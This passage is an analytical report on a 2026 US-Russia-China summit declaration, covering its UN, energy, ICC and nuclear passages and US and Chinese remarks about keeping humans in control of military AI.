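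It begins with a commitment by the three countries, as permanent members of the Security Council, to reform the UN so that it responds better to global challenges and conforms to its "fundamental mission" of peace and security. They did not name any reforms, and changing the UN's charter would also require the consent of Britain and France, the other two permanent members. Putin gave some idea of what he had in mind when he accused the UN and the International Criminal Court of exceeding their mandates. If the other two leaders meant the same, they wanted a UN that does less, which would make UN rules on military AI less likely.

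On energy, the three countries "plan to" produce and supply more refined petroleum products, such as petrol and diesel, but they gave no quantities or dates. They also reaffirmed the importance of stable energy flows. Attacks during the war in Iran had repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil from the Middle East, but the leaders mentioned neither the war nor the strait.

The most pointed passage concerns the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offenses. The leaders called state consent and the immunities of state officials "of paramount importance" and agreed that the court "must not abuse" its jurisdiction. The court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023 over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, and Trump's administration has imposed sanctions on court officials. None of the three countries belongs to the court, and "state consent"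 refers to the argument that a court has no authority over countries that never joined it. The court holds that it can try crimes committed on the territory of a country that accepts its jurisdiction, as Ukraine does.

The nuclear passage comes last and has two sentences. In one, the leaders "reaffirmed" that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the American and Soviet leaders, first agreed on those words in Geneva in 1985. Russia signed a statement repeating them in January 2022, invaded Ukraine the next month and put its nuclear forces on higher alert within days. The sentence is worth having because a refusal by any of the three to repeat it would be alarming, but it has not kept governments from making nuclear threats.

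In the other sentence, which is new, the leaders said their three countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. "Will conduct" is firmer than "plan to" in the fuel passage, though the leaders didn't specify who would take part, where or when. American, Russian and Chinese officials had already discussed nuclear policy together since 2009, in a forum that also includes Britain and France. The new dialogue leaves out those two countries, which is odd given how long Moscow insisted on including them in any wider nuclear talks.

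China shifted its position slightly. In October it offered Washington no three-way nuclear talks of any kind, and five weeks later it had promised some. Beijing can still say that its policy hasn't changed, because what it had rejected was three-way negotiations on disarmament, and this is a three-way dialogue on something else.

Such a dialogue could be useful without limiting anyone's arsenal, for example by arranging advance notice of missile launches. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile launches, and Russia and China signed a similar agreement in 2009, but the United States and China are not known to have one. A three-way agreement could fill that gap while requiring China to disclose only a few facts about each test. Officials could also discuss the reported ideas about AI in nuclear command, since those also concern risk.

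The promise to prevent proliferation is about other countries' weapons. It is the closest the declaration comes to "denuclearization" in the usual sense.

### One text in two versions

The opening lines of the two English versions differ, mostly in protocol. China's version has a title beginning "China-Russia-U.S." and lists Xi first. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists Trump first and Xi last. Putin is in the middle in both. Governments often arrange joint documents this way so that each appears first in its own copy.

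The White House's title for Xi is more unusual. It calls him "State Chairman", which is closer to the literal Chinese, while Xinhua uses "President", China's own English translation. Some American critics of Beijing avoid "president" because it suggests an elected leader. The White House may have avoided it for the same reason, or a translator may just have been literal.

There is no sign of a substantive disagreement like the one over the November call. Xinhua's text matches the English passages quoted by Reuters and Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, apart from one missing "the". The White House posted its version at least two and a half hours after Xinhua, but this time the later publisher could not add a point of its own.

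The declaration is therefore better evidence of what Beijing accepted than either readout of the call. Washington alone could decide to put "denuclearization" in its own readout, but all three governments had to approve the declaration, which does not contain the word. The simplest explanation is that China would not agree to it, though Russia, or even American officials who disliked the term, could also have objected.

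### Goals, forecasts and results

The table sets the declaration beside the subjects that officials and the South China Morning Post's unnamed sources had connected with the meeting.

| Subject | Who had named it | In the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | State Department, after the call | In the title and the UN passage |
| Denuclearization | State Department, Trump | Absent |
| Statement against nuclear war | South China Morning Post's sources | Present |
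| AI in nuclear command | South China Morning Post's sources | Absent |
| Ban on AI cyberattacks against nuclear command | South China Morning Post's sources | Absent |
| War in Ukraine | Putin, reportedly | Absent |
| War in Iran | Trump | Absent, apart from "stable energy flows" |
| International Criminal Court | Trump, in his opening remarks | Present |

The leaders adopted the uncontroversial one of the two goals in the State Department's readout. On the other, Lotz notes that the declaration contains no specific reductions and no timetable for negotiations. Lotz adds that analysts had not expected a major result on arms control, which was reasonable given how often China had refused.

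Segye Ilbo's summary of the South China Morning Post's report had hinted at the passages on the UN and the court by mentioning global governance. The three leaders evidently found it easier to agree on their dislike of an international court than on anything involving their own weapons.

AI is the most interesting omission from the text the three leaders signed. Trump, Xi and Putin could have repeated the Lima sentence on human control with almost no downside for anyone. The governments haven't explained why they didn't. Perhaps Moscow objected, Trump didn't want to adopt his predecessor's wording, or officials ran out of time. The promised dialogue could cover AI, but no one has to raise it.

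### What Trump and Xi said about AI

The two presidents sounded far apart on AI in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation and warned that rules could hold back innovation, while Xi called for safety cooperation and for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump made his remark at the APEC leaders' meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), so he had a wider audience than Xi.

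Reuters reports that Trump also said he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), writes that he spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. This is compatible with his opposition to global rules if he meant an understanding between two governments with no international body to enforce it. His administration's votes against the UN resolutions on military AI support this reading.

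In China's account of the talks, as Thorbecke relays it, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the phrase before. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports on his September talks with Trump, where Xi also proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. The phrase is general enough to cover a chatbot, a power grid or a missile, and it doesn't specify what a person would have to do to be in control.

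Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was much more specific. The day after the summit, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Bessent described the agreement in that interview in three ways that don't mean the same thing. The version above covers "any" military decision, which would include a drone choosing a target. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. The last two versions might allow a drone to choose its own target. All three cover a nuclear strike, which would count as major on any reading.

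Bessent's agreement covers more decisions than the Lima statement but may require less of the people making them. In Lima, the two governments promised human *control* over nuclear use. Bessent spoke of humans being *involved*, which would include an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen.

There is also no public text to settle the question. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" could suggest a document, but people often talk that way about things nobody has written down. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

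Bessent's account is plausible, because China had accepted human control over nuclear weapons in 2024 and Xi was asking for human control of AI in general that same week. But, as with the State Department's sentence about denuclearization, an American official reported that China had agreed to something specific, and the Chinese account is vaguer. Bessent is also an unusual person to announce a military understanding. That may be because he was the administration's public voice on the AI dialogue with China, but one would still want some confirmation from the Pentagon or the White House before treating the understanding as settled policy.

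The understanding, whatever its exact content, is between the US and China only, so it isn't the three-way rule on AI that the South China Morning Post's sources had described.

It also did not slow the competition between the two countries. On 16 November, the day Beijing confirmed the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using for cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding. He has a point, since rivals can agree on a safety rule without trusting each other, as Washington and Moscow did throughout the Cold War. But a government worried about falling behind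 has less reason to accept limits on how fast its own systems act.

The separate AI dialogue would be the natural place to work out details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had said the dialogue would meet by November. Bessent did not mention it in the remarks AsiaOne published.

### How people judged the summit

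Trump rated the meeting 12 on a scale of zero to 10. At a press conference the next day, he called it "one of the most momentous international summits in many years" and said that the three countries had "formally agreed" that nuclear conflict must never happen, according to Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026). It was their first three-way declaration of this kind, but it only reaffirmed a principle that all three countries had endorsed in 2022.

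Wang Yi called the meeting a "peace summit" and said that the leaders had explained their strategic intentions to one another in person and established a "new paradigm" for relations among major powers. The language is grand, but the argument behind it is reasonable. Even without a treaty, leaders who have heard a rival's intentions directly may be less likely to misread them in a crisis. But nobody can measure that benefit, and Wang, as foreign minister of the host country, would not have called the meeting a disappointment in any case.

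Xi said the seeds planted at the meeting would "take root, sprout, blossom and bear fruit". Putin called the talks highly productive and the format useful, but he described the declaration less favorably.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but added, "We need much more than rhetoric." He told AP that the meeting, which lasted one afternoon, could at best start a process leading to sustained talks on smaller arsenals, and that the world needed more than "diplomatic theater". He was judging the summit by its effect on the number of weapons, the aim Trump had set for it.

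Other critics cared more about who benefited. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said that Putin had escaped his "pariah status" while Trump "gained a photo opportunity he didn't need". Eyal found the attack on international courts more interesting than the nuclear passage. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Democrats in the US Senate, called the summit "a historic embarrassment" weeks after Trump's party had lost control of Congress. His complaint about a photo opportunity was close to Eyal's.

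Analysts in CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy* (2026) saw political gains for all three leaders. On nuclear weapons, though, Beijing did best. It committed only to a dialogue with no set date, and the other two presidents thanked it in writing for hosting. Trump got the meeting he had been asking for since October, but he did not get to discuss the subject he had wanted to raise.

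### The next steps

Wang said after the summit that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, meaning through officials below the rank of minister. In the remarks Reuters carried, he did not connect this to the nuclear dialogue or give a date for it. Working-level coordination could mean arms control experts comparing launch procedures, or diplomats arranging the next photo opportunity. The choice of officials would be an early sign of which it is, because a serious discussion of nuclear risk needs people from the three militaries.

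Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They had left two trade issues for that meeting, the tariff truce and proposed tariff cuts on some $30 billion of each country's goods, so trade was already likely to take up much of their time.
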